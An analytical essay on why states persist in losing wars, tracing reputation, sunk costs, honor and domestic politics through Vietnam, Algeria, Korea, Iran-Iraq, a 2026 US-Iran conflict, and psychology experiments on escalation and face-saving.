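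He found no such device for ground troops. He wrote in March that there were "no obvious circuit-breakers", because once troops were in Vietnam the United States could hardly take them out "without admitting defeat". Ball predicted that heavy casualties would begin a "well-nigh irreversible process". In his memo, McNamara recommended the build-up but conceded that it would make any later withdrawal "even more difficult and even more costly".

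The troops' mission also expanded. The first Marines, who landed in March, were there to guard an air base. In April Johnson allowed troops to fight from coastal enclaves, which they could leave quickly by sea. By summer they had permission to seek out and destroy the enemy anywhere in the country. This strategy had no natural limit, since the number of troops it required depended on how many the enemy sent in reply. The State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1965) shows that on 27 August the military chiefs listed national prestige, credibility and honor among the things now at stake.

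Before the build-up, Washington could have blamed a collapse on Saigon. McNaughton's annex suggested publicizing the "congenital impossibility" of the South Vietnamese case, or using the next coup or outburst of anti-American feeling as a reason to leave. HKS Student Policy Review's *On the Anniversary of the Fall of Saigon* (2025) quotes Bundy making a similar point in June 1965, that any decision to cut losses should rest on a finding that the Vietnamese were not meeting their obligations. That excuse became less believable once an American army was doing much of the fighting. In early 1966 McNaughton noted in his diary a point from an article that McNamara had mentioned to him, that a great power can absorb political defeats but not military ones, and that the great mistake had been to let a political defeat become a military one.

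In the war of attrition model, the gap between winning and quitting, *W*, is constant. In Vietnam it widened as the war went on, because quitting kept getting worse. A president who sensibly ignored past losses could still find that leaving would make him worse off than if he had left a year earlier. Yet North Vietnam had more at stake from the beginning. In a later interview, Ball said he had been convinced that the United States could never win a war that was peripheral to its own interests and vital to the other side's.

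### Doubts without withdrawal, 1966–68

Other officials besides Ball had doubts. In April 1965 the CIA director, John McCone, predicted demands for an "ever-increasing commitment" of Americans without much better odds of victory, according to Time's *Pentagon Papers*. In late 1965 McNamara recommended raising the force to about 400,000 in 1966 and 600,000 in 1967. Around the same time, he told Johnson that relying on military action alone would be "suicide", Basha i Novosejt reports.

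A year later, McNamara was gloomier. In *Actions Recommended for Vietnam* (1966), he wrote that he saw "no reasonable way to bring the war to an end soon". He added that the enemy could apparently more than replace its losses (*Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*). But he recommended leveling off the American force rather than bringing it home.

In 1967 the commanders asked for 200,000 more men. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara (1967) calculated that this would mean calling up the reserves, adding about 500,000 men to the armed forces and spending another $10 billion in the next budget. He also expected irresistible pressure to extend the ground war into Cambodia and Laos, which would enlarge a war that the United States would eventually have to leave.

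The build-up came close to its limit after the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks on South Vietnamese cities in early 1968. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked for more than 200,000 additional troops. According to RallyPoint's *Task Force Sends Memo to the President*, Johnson's advisers recommended sending 22,000 and making the other 185,000 depend on later events. At the end of March Johnson restricted the bombing of the North, offered talks and announced that he would not run again, but he did not begin a withdrawal.

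### Nixon's search for an exit

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. That month his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the presence of 500,000 Americans had made Vietnam important, whatever it had been worth before, because confidence in American promises now depended on it. Ball had warned about this process, but Kissinger used it as a reason not to leave quickly.

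Nixon promised "peace with honor". He brought troops home in stages while the United States trained and armed South Vietnamese forces to replace them, a policy he called Vietnamization. In a speech in November 1969, he said that an American defeat and humiliation would encourage recklessness among hostile great powers. When he sent troops into Cambodia in April 1970, he warned that the United States must not act like "a pitiful, helpless giant".

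The Paris agreement of January 1973 brought home the remaining troops and the American prisoners of war, but it let North Vietnamese soldiers stay in the South. Saigon fell in April 1975. (What adversaries concluded from this is a separate question from why the Americans stayed.)

Historians disagree about whether Nixon expected South Vietnam to survive. Jeffrey Kimball and Ken Hughes argue that he and Kissinger came to want only a "decent interval" between the American departure and South Vietnam's defeat, so that the defeat would look like Saigon's fault. Kissinger wrote that phrase in his notes for talks with China in 1971. In August 1972, a White House tape recorded him telling Nixon they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two. Nixon and Kissinger later insisted that the peace agreement could have lasted if Congress had not cut aid and banned further American bombing.

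Domestic politics also affected the timing. Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary in December 1970 that Kissinger opposed a full withdrawal in 1971 because South Vietnam might then run into trouble before the 1972 election.

### What the later years cost

About 400 Americans had died in Vietnam by the time Johnson spoke at Johns Hopkins in April 1965. The table shows rounded figures for American troops and for deaths from all causes. The death figures come from the casualty records of the US National Archives.

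| Period | US troops at end of period | US deaths during period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1964 | 23,000 | 400 |
| 1965 | 184,000 | 1,900 |
| 1966 | 385,000 | 6,400 |
| 1967 | 486,000 | 11,400 |
| 1968 | 536,000 | 16,900 |
| 1969 | 475,000 | 11,800 |
| 1970 | 335,000 | 6,200 |
| 1971 | 157,000 | 2,400 |
| 1972 | 24,000 | 800 |

About 58,200 Americans died in the war. About 85% of them died after 1966, the year McNamara told Johnson he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon. About 21,000 died after 1968, while Nixon was looking for acceptable terms. In 1968, an average of about 1,400 Americans died each month, nearly three times the rate McNamara had forecast for the end of 1965.

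Vietnamese losses were far greater. More than 100,000 South Vietnamese soldiers died from 1969 to 1972 alone, and the HKS Student Policy Review essay puts total deaths in the war from 1965 to the American withdrawal at well over a million.

### What were the leaders protecting?

McNaughton's percentages are the most famous evidence that the United States fought for its reputation, but they are not measurements. He marked the memo "first draft". Daniel Ellsberg, who was then McNaughton's assistant and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said in a remark quoted by Basha i Novosejt that officials wrote such papers knowing that others might see or leak them, and sometimes to supply arguments for ideas that the drafter thought terrible. McNaughton's lists also changed. Time reports that in January 1965 McNamara had approved a statement by McNaughton that the real aim was to contain China.

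His diary is better evidence of what he thought, because he kept it secret. In it he described himself as favoring withdrawal under "the best possible cover", which shows that he wanted to leave but worried about how leaving would look.

Some officials also believed that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbors would follow like dominoes. According to *McNamara in April 1965* (2017), a set of notes on a history course's website, McNamara thought the alternative to fighting was a "Red Asia" under Chinese domination. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, an extract from his 1971 memoir, Johnson wrote that he had expected communism to spread at least as far as Singapore. This belief overlaps with the concern for credibility, because a neighbor might fall if its government no longer trusted American protection. But a neighbor might also fall because communist forces could now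 reach it more easily, which has nothing to do with reputation.

The two motives do, however, imply different views of a failed war. If the goal was to keep the territory, then fighting and losing would be worse than leaving, since the United States would have taken casualties and gained nothing. Bundy and McNaughton both thought a failed effort could be worth making if people saw it. That makes sense only if much of the effort's value lay in what observers would think. Their view is the strongest evidence in the memos that credibility was a real motive and not just a slogan for the public.

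The historian Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that President Johnson was protecting his own standing and his party's at least as much as the country's. The HKS essay quotes Logevall's description of a president who privately doubted both that the war could succeed and "that the outcome truly mattered to American and Western security". Johnson's memoir partly supports Logevall, since one reason it gives for staying is the fear of a destructive debate at home about "who lost Vietnam", like the one that followed the communist victory in China.

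Johnson's handling of the build-up also suggests that domestic politics influenced him. McNamara wanted him to call up the reserves and raise taxes, which would have shown foreign governments that the United States was preparing for a serious war. Johnson refused. Basha i Novosejt reports that he feared a "war psychosis" would endanger his Medicare and voting rights bills. But Johnson claimed in his memoir that he also worried a large call-up might lead China and the Soviet Union to increase their aid to the North.

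Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of power politics, saw this mixture of motives at the time. In The New York Review of Books in September 1965, he defined a nation's prestige as its reputation for power and accused the government of confusing that reputation with power itself. He argued that prestige rests on a country's whole record and survives individual defeats. France's prestige had risen after it gave up its losing wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 had done the United States little lasting harm. He thought the escalation in Vietnam was already doing more damage than a retreat would. He also suspected that officials had come to equate the nation's prestige with their own, since changing course would mean admitting they had been wrong for years.

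Morgenthau's examples do not fully answer Johnson's worry. A country can keep its reputation for power but lose its reputation for resolve if others believe that it could fight but won't. And France, unlike the United States, had no global network of allies relying on its promise to defend them. Still, Morgenthau's suspicion about officials fits the record well, though we can't tell from the memos how far it explains their choices. In 1965, staying in Vietnam served both the country's credibility abroad and Johnson's own at home, so he never had to make a choice between them that would have shown which he valued more.

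## Why is it hard to end a war once face is at stake?

A government that gives way before a war loses what was in dispute and perhaps some of its reputation. Once fighting starts, giving way becomes harder for three reasons. The enemy studies every offer to talk for signs of exhaustion. The government has told its own people and the world what it is fighting for, so accepting less means a visible retreat. And each side wants the other to take the first step toward peace. American leaders faced all three problems in Vietnam, and the same problems have delayed peace in wars with very different stakes.

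### How a peace offer can fail

Suppose governments A and B have been at war for a year, and an even split of the disputed land is worth 50 to each. B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is close to exhaustion. If B fights for another year, it will lose 12 from the fighting, then get terms worth 80 if A is exhausted and 50 if not. Holding out would therefore gain B 9 on average (30% of the extra 30), which is less than the 12 it would lose, so B would accept an even split today.

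Now A proposes those terms. B knows that exhausted governments ask for talks in, say, 60% of seasons and other governments in 20%. By Bayes' rule, the offer raises B's estimate of the probability that A is exhausted from 30% to 56%. Holding out now gains B about 17 on average, so B refuses terms it would have accepted if they had not come from A.

B replies that it will talk only if A first gives up a certain town. The town matters little, but giving it up would confirm B's guess, so A refuses and announces that it will never negotiate under threat. After that, A can't hand over the town without openly backing down. B makes an equally firm statement, and both statements then stand in the way of next season's offer.

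Governments that are not exhausted can foresee this, so they make fewer offers to talk. If only 5% of them still asked for talks in a given season, an offer would raise B's estimate of the chance that its opponent is exhausted to 84%.

A peace offer doesn't have to look like weakness. If strong governments ask for talks as often as exhausted ones, the enemy can't tell from an offer whether a government is exhausted. A side that has just won a battle can also propose talks with little risk of looking weak.

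### Explanations without face

Fearon's two main reasons for war, private information and distrust, can also explain why wars last. If the two sides disagree about their strength, they learn from each battle and can settle once their expectations are close enough. Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), studied how governments in the First World War revised their demands as they learned more. He argued, though, that some leaders raised their demands because they feared punishment at home for a moderate defeat. Powell doubts that learning can explain very long wars, since armies should discover much sooner which is stronger. He puts more weight on distrust, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

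*The Beholders of Time* (Lawrence, 2023) summarizes Alex Weisiger's version of this argument. Fighting can show who is stronger, but it does little to make an enemy's promises trustworthy, so nothing guarantees that a war over distrust will end in a negotiated settlement. In Weisiger's account, the worst wars begin when a declining state attacks a rising one and keeps making large demands even after defeats. The attacked state concludes that its enemy is aggressive by nature and refuses to settle unless the enemy's leaders are removed.

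Statistical studies give limited support to either view. Lawrence cites Scott Bennett and Allan Stam's finding that the time a war has already lasted does not itself make it last longer. If quitting usually became more humiliating with every month, old wars should be harder to end than new ones. The finding fits the simple war of attrition, in which the chance of quitting stays the same, better than the growing trap in Vietnam. Lawrence expected wars started by states with a reputation for aggression to last longer, but found that they were shorter. However, he measured how states had treated third countries, not how much leaders wanted to protect a reputation.

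What governments argue about in a particular war offers some clues to why it is hard to end. If they are worried about face, we would expect them to argue over who asked for talks, who moves first and what to call the result. If they distrust each other, they should argue over guarantees and over land or weapons that would matter in another war. If slow learning is the obstacle, peace should follow decisive news from the front.

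### France in Algeria

France fought the National Liberation Front (FLN), which wanted independence for Algeria, from November 1954 to March 1962. In *The Credibility Trap*, Fisher (2016) quotes Philip Gordon, a former US National Security Council official, on why France stayed when the war looked lost: "if you pull out of Algeria, boy, you lose face". Gordon was an American speaking half a century later, but the history of the peace talks partly supports his explanation.

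The FLN published its terms on the first day of the war. If France recognized Algerian sovereignty, Algeria would respect French cultural and economic interests and let French residents choose their nationality. In 1956 the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, sent envoys to secret talks, but he wanted a ceasefire first, then elections, and only then negotiations. The FLN wanted France to recognize independence before any ceasefire. In October 1958 Charles de Gaulle, who had since come to power, offered a "peace of the brave" and invited fighters to come forward under a white flag of truce. The FLN took this as a demand for surrender and refused.

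De Gaulle dropped his demand for a ceasefire before talks in early 1961, and formal talks began at Évian that May. They stalled over the Sahara, where France had found oil and tested nuclear weapons, until he conceded it in September. The accords of March 1962 led to Algerian independence and gave France guarantees for its settlers, a 15-year lease on a naval base and five more years' use of its desert test sites. The guarantees soon meant little, because most of the roughly one million settlers fled that year. France ended up with roughly the FLN's opening terms plus some leases, after about 25,000 French soldiers and several hundred thousand Algerians had died.

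The two sides' slowness to learn each other's strength explains little about why the Algerian war lasted, since French forces had badly weakened the guerrillas by 1960 and France left anyway. Distrust explains more, because guerrillas who go home during a ceasefire can't easily take up arms again. The FLN therefore had a practical reason to demand recognition first, and the settlers had good reason to doubt any promise about their future. Algeria was also legally part of France, so France had a lot to lose besides face. Concern for face best explains the quarrel over the white flag and some of the years lost to preconditions. The war ended after de Gaulle decided that Algeria was not worth holding, and three-quarters of those who voted in a January 1961 referendum backed him on self-determination.

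### The Korean armistice talks

The Korean talks opened on 10 July 1951, when the armies were not far from where the war had begun a year earlier. Delegates from the American-led UN Command drove to the talks under white flags to signal safe conduct, and communist photographers recorded what looked like a surrender. Admiral C. Turner Joy, who led the delegation, complained that his hosts had given him a chair noticeably lower than his North Korean counterpart's.

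By May 1952 the two sides in the Korean War had settled almost everything except the return of prisoners. China and North Korea wanted all of them back, as the 1949 Geneva Convention seemed to require. The UN Command refused to send anyone home by force, and its interviews that April suggested that only about 70,000 of the roughly 170,000 people it held would go willingly. Violence by anti-communist prisoners in the camps influenced some of the answers. President Truman publicly ruled out an armistice that meant "turning over human beings for slaughter or slavery". China also stood to lose face if its soldiers refused to go home. About two-thirds of the Chinese prisoners eventually did refuse, and most of them chose Taiwan, where the losing side in China's civil war had set up its government.

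In July 1952 North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was inclined to accept the American terms. China's leader, Mao Zedong, advised against it. He argued, much as Pericles had about Megara, that conceding under heavy bombing would only encourage the enemy to press harder.

In December 1952 the UN General Assembly adopted an Indian plan to place prisoners who refused to go home under a neutral commission. China and the Soviet Union rejected it, but the communist side agreed to much the same arrangement on 8 June 1953. The armistice followed on 27 July.

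The United States could thus have had an armistice in the spring of 1952 by returning every prisoner, and the communist side could have had one in December on nearly the terms it later accepted. From May 1952 to the armistice, the front line hardly moved, but the UN side suffered roughly 125,000 casualties, most of them South Korean, and the communist side probably suffered about twice as many.

Once the front in Korea stopped moving, neither side learned much about the other's strength. Distrust mattered mainly at the end, when Syngman Rhee, the South Korean president, released about 27,000 prisoners to sabotage the armistice. The United States promised him a defense treaty to get him to accept it. Face fits the dispute over prisoners better than either of these explanations, though Truman also had a moral objection to sending prisoners home against their will. After 1945 the Western Allies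 had forced Soviet prisoners to go home, where many died or were sent to labor camps.

Joseph Stalin had a reason to prolong the war that had little to do with face. In August 1952 he told the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the war was wearing on the Americans and that the North Koreans had lost nothing but casualties. His death in March 1953 removed that obstacle, and his successors decided within weeks to seek an end to the war.

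### Iran and Iraq, 1982–88

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, days after its president, Saddam Hussein, renounced the treaty that fixed their border. He soon proposed a short truce, but Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, refused it. In March 1981 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Hashemi Rafsanjani, said that Iran would accept no ceasefire until Saddam's government fell.

By June 1982 Iran had recovered most of its lost land. Saddam offered a ceasefire and said he was withdrawing his remaining troops. Iran instead invaded Iraq on 13 July, demanding Saddam's removal and reparations of $100 billion or more. In July 1988 Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution that provided for a return to the border and an inquiry into who was responsible for the war. Saddam stayed in power and Iraq paid no reparations. These terms were about the same as Iran could have had in 1982, or slightly worse, since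 Iraqi troops held some Iranian land until 1990. Most of the war's several hundred thousand deaths came in the six extra years.

Iran had good reason to distrust Saddam. Some of its commanders argued in 1982 that he would rearm and attack again, and two years after the war ended, he invaded Kuwait. Iran's case resembles the wars Weisiger describes, in which one side comes to believe that its enemy is aggressive by nature. But in Weisiger's account, that belief forms because the attacker refuses to reduce its demands after defeats, and Saddam had reduced his.

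Events at the front also affected Iran's willingness to keep fighting. Capturing the Faw peninsula in 1986 kept Iran hopeful, but Iraq retook it in about two days in April 1988. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards, then wrote to Khomeini that he expected no victory for five years and listed the huge quantities of weapons he would need.

Khomeini's announcement of the ceasefire is the clearest evidence that face was at stake. He compared his decision to drinking poison and reminded Iranians that he had pledged to fight to his last breath. He also said that if he had any *aberu* (Persian for face or good name), he had traded it with God. Distrust probably explains Iran's decision to invade Iraq in 1982 better than face does. But Iran's leaders had made Saddam's fall a public condition of peace, which made it much harder to stop fighting when their offensives failed.

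### The United States and Iran in 2026

Rezaei is now secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, and Iran is at war with the United States. American and Israeli forces attacked in February 2026, and President Donald Trump sought Iran's unconditional surrender, as Stephen N R (2026) recounts in *Trump demanded unconditional surrender. Iran forced a deal*. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire after about 40 days. On 18 June they signed a memorandum that was supposed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and lead to a final agreement within 60 days.

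Each side presented the memorandum as the other's defeat. Trump suggested that it amounted to Iran's surrender (CNN, *Trump suggests Iran agreement is "unconditional surrender"*, 2026). Iran's military claimed victory, while hardliners protested against the negotiators (The Week, *'Humiliated them'*, 2026). Within days, the United States accused Iran of attacking ships in the strait, and full fighting resumed on 8 July.

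In August Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, defended negotiating, saying that it did not mean surrender and that his government was proceeding with "dignity" (Xinhua's *Iran's president says negotiation with U.S. does not mean surrender* (2026)). In September, Xinhua's *Iranian security official says no talks with U.S. until conditions met* (2026) reported an exchange much like the round between A and B. Trump wrote that Iran wanted a deal "quickly and badly", and Rezaei answered within a day: "No talks until Iran's conditions are met. Period!" In November a senior Iranian official ruled out talks until Washington took practical steps on seven conditions (Press TV's *Source* (2026)). Two weeks later, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi presented the American interest in talks as a retreat from the demand for surrender (Press TV's *Iran FM* (2026)).

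Such readings may sometimes be correct. Elliott Abrams, a former US envoy for Iran, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Iran Negotiations* that Trump's wish for a quick end left him with no real bargaining position and encouraged Iran to ask for more.

But Ravid (2026), in *Why Washington and Tehran keep talking past each other*, calls mistrust the fundamental obstacle. Iranian officials believe the United States used earlier negotiations as cover for attacks, and American officials doubt the Revolutionary Guards would honor a deal. Ravid also quotes the analyst Karim Sadjadpour, who says the Persian word for "compromiser" is "practically a slur" in Iranian politics. Iran's demand for guarantees against further attacks fits the commitment account. Concern for face better explains the argument over which side is more eager to talk, since settling it would not make either side's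 promises more reliable.

In early December, strikes on shipping and an American naval blockade continued, and mediation had been largely stalled for weeks (Reuters, *Iranian president says Iran is ready for dialogue with US*, 2026). On 4 December, Pezeshkian said Iran was still ready for dialogue, although the United States had attacked it three times during past talks. The same day, Trump said resuming intensive combat "would certainly make sense". Russo (2026), in *Is Iran Diplomacy as Dead as It Looks?*, points out that Iran has never published its seven conditions as a concise list, which may leave it room to accept less without openly backing down.

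## How can reputation be told apart from sunk costs, honor and domestic politics?

A leader who keeps fighting a losing war may want other countries to see that he doesn't back down. He may also hate to waste what the country has already spent, think giving in would be dishonorable regardless of the consequences, or fear that people at home would remove him. All four motives lead to the same decision, and he can usually justify it with whichever motive sounds best.

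What leaders say is therefore weak evidence, and the Vietnam memos showed that even private papers need careful reading. Dafoe and colleagues note that "smoking-gun" quotations in which leaders bring up reputation or status are easy to compile. But a list of quotations doesn't compare the disputes leaders fought over with those they settled. If leaders talk about credibility in both, such talk can't explain why they fought.

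### What each motive predicts

A better approach is to look for conditions that should strengthen one motive and leave the others alone.

| Motive | A leader should hold out longer when | The motive should weaken when |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for resolve | More potential opponents are watching and he expects more disputes | The dispute is secret, or he expects no later ones |
| Sunk costs | The country has already spent more | Little has gone into the war so far |
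| Honor | The insult is worse, even if nobody is watching | The other side apologizes or makes amends |
| Domestic politics | An election is near, or people blame him personally for the war | His position is safe, or a predecessor started the war |

Dafoe and colleagues describe one such test. The political scientist Barbara Walter found that governments have more reason to resist a separatist group when many other groups might later demand valuable land. Reputation explains this pattern much better than sunk costs do, because the number of groups that might rebel in future doesn't depend on how much a government has already spent fighting the first one.

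In most wars, though, these conditions change together. By its fourth year, a war has taken more lives and money than it had by its second, more governments have formed a view of it, and the leader has made more speeches promising to win. Experimenters can change one condition at a time, but only with small stakes.

### Investing in a failing project

In 1976, the American psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment. He asked 240 business students to play a finance executive. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get $10 million for research. The other half read that an earlier executive had made the choice. All of them then saw how both divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions.

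Students who had made a bad choice themselves gave the failing division about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the same choice gave it about $9 million. The company had spent the same amount in both cases, so sunk costs can't explain the difference. The first group behaved more like leaders defending their own record.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. The replication left out a step in which the students Staw made responsible for the first choice had to justify it in writing. If that step matters, people may escalate partly because they have defended a choice and not just because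 they made it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), an earlier study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both added to escalation, but that it could occur without them.

Some people hold on to a bad investment even when they have no earlier choice to defend. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one for free. Even so, 23% kept the worse lottery. People value things more once they own them, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about a third of the effect. Sunk costs can therefore influence people even when they have no rival or voters to consider.

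### Paying to avoid looking weak

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Bert Brown, an opponent who was secretly working for him exploited the participants in a bargaining game. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and others that they had looked good. Johnson (1971), in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, reports that the humiliated participants retaliated more often and more harshly, even though retaliating reduced their own earnings. The opponent had treated both groups equally badly, so the audience's remarks explain the difference in retaliation.

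Johnson, also a psychologist, ran a similar test with 20 male students. Each could move toward a goal worth 3,000 points or one worth 1,000. An opponent, again working for the experimenter, threatened to fine each student 3,000 points if he went for the larger goal. The fine would cancel the gain, so a student who believed the threat could gain nothing by defying it. A man plotted the moves on a wall map for half the students, and an attractive woman did so for the other half, because Johnson expected men to care more about how they looked to her.

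| Response to the threat | Male observer | Female observer |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in at once | 9 | 2 |
| Resisted, then gave in | 1 | 4 |
| Never gave in | 0 | 4 |

The students with the female observer thought their opponent was more foolish but less greedy, and they cared less about the fine. Johnson concluded that they had come to see the threat as a personal attack instead of a move in a contest for money.

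With only ten students in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. But the students do not seem to have been trying to deter later challenges, since the opponent was the same in both groups and the woman at the map wasn't going to challenge anyone later. An audience can therefore make people more stubborn even when impressing it brings no future benefit, so finding that leaders fight harder in public isn't enough to show that they want a useful reputation. Researchers also have to show that the prospect of later disputes affects how hard leaders fight.

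Allan Teger, another psychologist, ran dollar auctions in the 1970s and asked the players about their motives. Early in the bidding they mostly talked about winning money. Once the bids had passed the value of the prize, they talked more about beating the other player. Their motive seems to have shifted from profit to saving face, but they had also spent more by then, so sunk costs may have kept them bidding. Continued bidding doesn't prove that either, since raising a bid can be profitable regardless of what a player has already spent, as the earlier table of bids showed.

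Kang (1991), in *Face Strategies in Negotiation*, warns that many early researchers brought in face only after seeing their results, to explain why bargainers were so competitive. He also describes an experiment in which Hiltrop and Rubin asked people to rate how weak various offers made a bargainer look. Bigger concessions made him look weaker, but only up to a point, after which he seemed to have no more face to lose. This suggests a more direct test, because a leader fighting mainly for face should become readier to settle after an unmistakable humiliation, while one who couldn't bear to waste past losses should not.

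### Voters and empty threats

Opinion at home can also stop a leader from backing down, even if no foreign government would draw any conclusion from it. Political scientists call the domestic penalty for making a threat and then backing down an "audience cost." Fearon argued in 1994 that this penalty can make public threats more believable abroad, because a leader who bluffs risks punishment at home.

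Michael Tomz used a survey of more than 1,100 American adults, published in 2007, to test whether the penalty exists. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. When the US president stayed out from the start, 33% disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49% when he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The result for the invaded country was the same either way, so the empty threat added 16 percentage points of disapproval. The most common reason people gave for disapproving was that the president had damaged the reputation or credibility of the United States.

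Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that this comparison mixes two complaints about a president who backs down, that he broke his word and that he made a threat some voters never wanted. When they measured the two separately, they found that earlier experiments had probably overstated how much people care about inconsistency. Jack Levy and colleagues had found in 2015 that people also marked down a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then went in, which they wouldn't do if they were simply rewarding resolve.

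Brutger and Kertzer followed this up in *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), using survey experiments and computer analysis of text. They found that the public does care about the country's reputation, but that hawks and doves mean different things by it. Hawks worry that the country will look inconsistent, while doves worry just as much that it will look belligerent and too eager to intervene. A president with hawkish supporters may therefore stay in a war to please them and honestly say that he is protecting the nation's reputation, while a president with dovish supporters could give the same reason for leaving. If a president with dovish supporters stays anyway, domestic politics is a less likely explanation.

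These experiments measure what people say about a hypothetical president an hour or less after learning about him. In a 2011 study of real crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard concluded that audience costs seldom mattered much. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough that they could back down, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said.

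### Leaders who expect punishment

Real leaders are sometimes punished personally for defeat, and the risk depends on whether people blame them for the war. In a 2011 study, Sarah Croco compared culpable leaders, who were in power when the war began or had political ties to the leader who was, with leaders who had inherited the war from a political opponent. Culpable leaders who did badly in the war were more likely to lose office, while the public tended to spare those who had inherited it. Culpable leaders were also more likely to end their wars on favorable terms, which Croco attributed to their greater reluctance to settle for less.

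Her comparison resembles Staw's experiment on a much larger scale. A new leader inherits the same war, the same dead and the same national reputation, but not the blame. If he quickly accepts terms that his predecessor refused, blame was probably part of the reason the predecessor kept fighting. The comparison is imperfect because a country tired of a war may choose a leader who has promised to end it.

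Hein Goemans explained why some leaders fight on when they expect to lose. A democratic leader who loses a war may lose office but will usually keep his freedom and his life. A highly repressive dictator can often survive a moderate defeat by crushing his opponents. Goemans found that leaders of regimes between these two types faced exile, prison or death after even a moderate defeat. For such a leader, a disastrous defeat is hardly worse than a small one, so even a 10% chance of victory can make it better for him personally to keep fighting. He would have this reason to fight on even if no other country were judging his resolve.

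### Separating the motives in one case

In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. Britain sent a fleet 8,000 miles to take them back, and about 900 people died in the war. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that "we were defending our honour as a nation" and the principle that aggressors should never succeed. The first reason is honor and the second is closer to deterrence. Her critics suspected a domestic political motive, since her government had been unpopular before the war and won a large majority the following year.

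Sunk costs can't explain why Britain sent the fleet to the Falklands in 1982, because it had not yet lost any lives. The value of the islands doesn't explain it well either, since in 1980 ministers had explored giving Argentina sovereignty and leasing the islands back. Reputation, honor and domestic politics all gave Britain reason to fight. Spain claimed Gibraltar, another British territory, so at least one other government had reason to watch closely. Argentina had used force, which made the seizure an insult. Parliament was furious with ministers for failing to prevent it.

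To separate these motives, a historian would need to find choices where they would lead to different decisions. Suppose Argentina had offered to leave the Falklands in return for a concession that only the two governments would know about. A prime minister who was worried about voters or Spain could have accepted. One who cared about honor for its own sake, or who expected more trouble from Argentina itself, might have refused.

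Official papers would help most if they showed ministers acting on one motive against their other interests, for example by rejecting a popular settlement because of its likely effect on Gibraltar. Even actual offers can be hard to interpret. In May Britain proposed that both sides withdraw and that a UN administrator run the islands during negotiations. This suggests that honor wasn't the only motive, but ministers may have expected Argentina to refuse and made the offer mainly to look reasonable to their allies.

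### When one motive feeds another

Sometimes the motives can't be separated even in principle, because one works through another. Observers may judge a leader by how he treats sunk costs, for instance. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) told participants about a company that had completed 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. They paired each participant with someone who had supposedly chosen either to finish the product or to drop it. Participants entrusted 60% of their money to partners who chose to finish and 47% to those who chose to stop. In a further experiment, people who chose to finish returned slightly more of the money they received, 35% against 31%.

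In related experiments, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment.

If foreign governments judge in the same way, a leader who has spent a great deal will lose more reputation by quitting, so it isn't a mistake for him to consider past spending. Kissinger's claim that sending half a million troops had made Vietnam important follows this reasoning. But the experiments measured trust in business partners, not judgments of an enemy's resolve, so they don't establish that governments judge this way.

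Dorison and colleagues also found that people were about equally likely to finish the product whether or not their partner could see the choice. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed how others would judge them. If so, a leader who behaves the same way in secret as in public might still be acting from a habitual concern for reputation.

Domestic politics overlaps with reputation too. Many of Tomz's respondents punished the president because they thought he had hurt the country's standing abroad. A leader who fears such voters has a domestic political motive that comes from the voters' concern for the country's reputation.

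Honor is probably the hardest motive to separate from reputation because, as Dafoe and colleagues note, the concept usually includes a concern for being seen as honorable. A man who answers an insult when nobody else is there meets the table's test for honor, but his community may have come to value that response because it once kept thieves and rivals away.

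## Which leaders fight for reputation?

Leaders differ in how much they want to look resolute. If this desire makes countries fight harder, leaders who feel it strongly should behave differently in disputes from those who don't. Nobody can measure the desire directly, so political scientists have compared leaders using rough substitutes: personality, whether they grew up in a region that prizes honor, and how long they have held office.

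### Self-monitoring

In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studies self-monitoring, a personality trait defined as the tendency to adjust one's behavior to the impression it makes on others. High self-monitors watch how people react to them and change their conduct to raise their standing. Low self-monitors are less interested in doing this, less skilled at it, and more concerned with being sincere. The trait has a large genetic component and changes little after childhood. Yarhi-Milo argues that high self-monitors' desire to look resolute is mostly intrinsic, meaning that they value the satisfaction of the image itself more than any later benefit. Colgan, Martínez Machain and colleagues discuss the book with her in *Roundtable XI-10* (2019).

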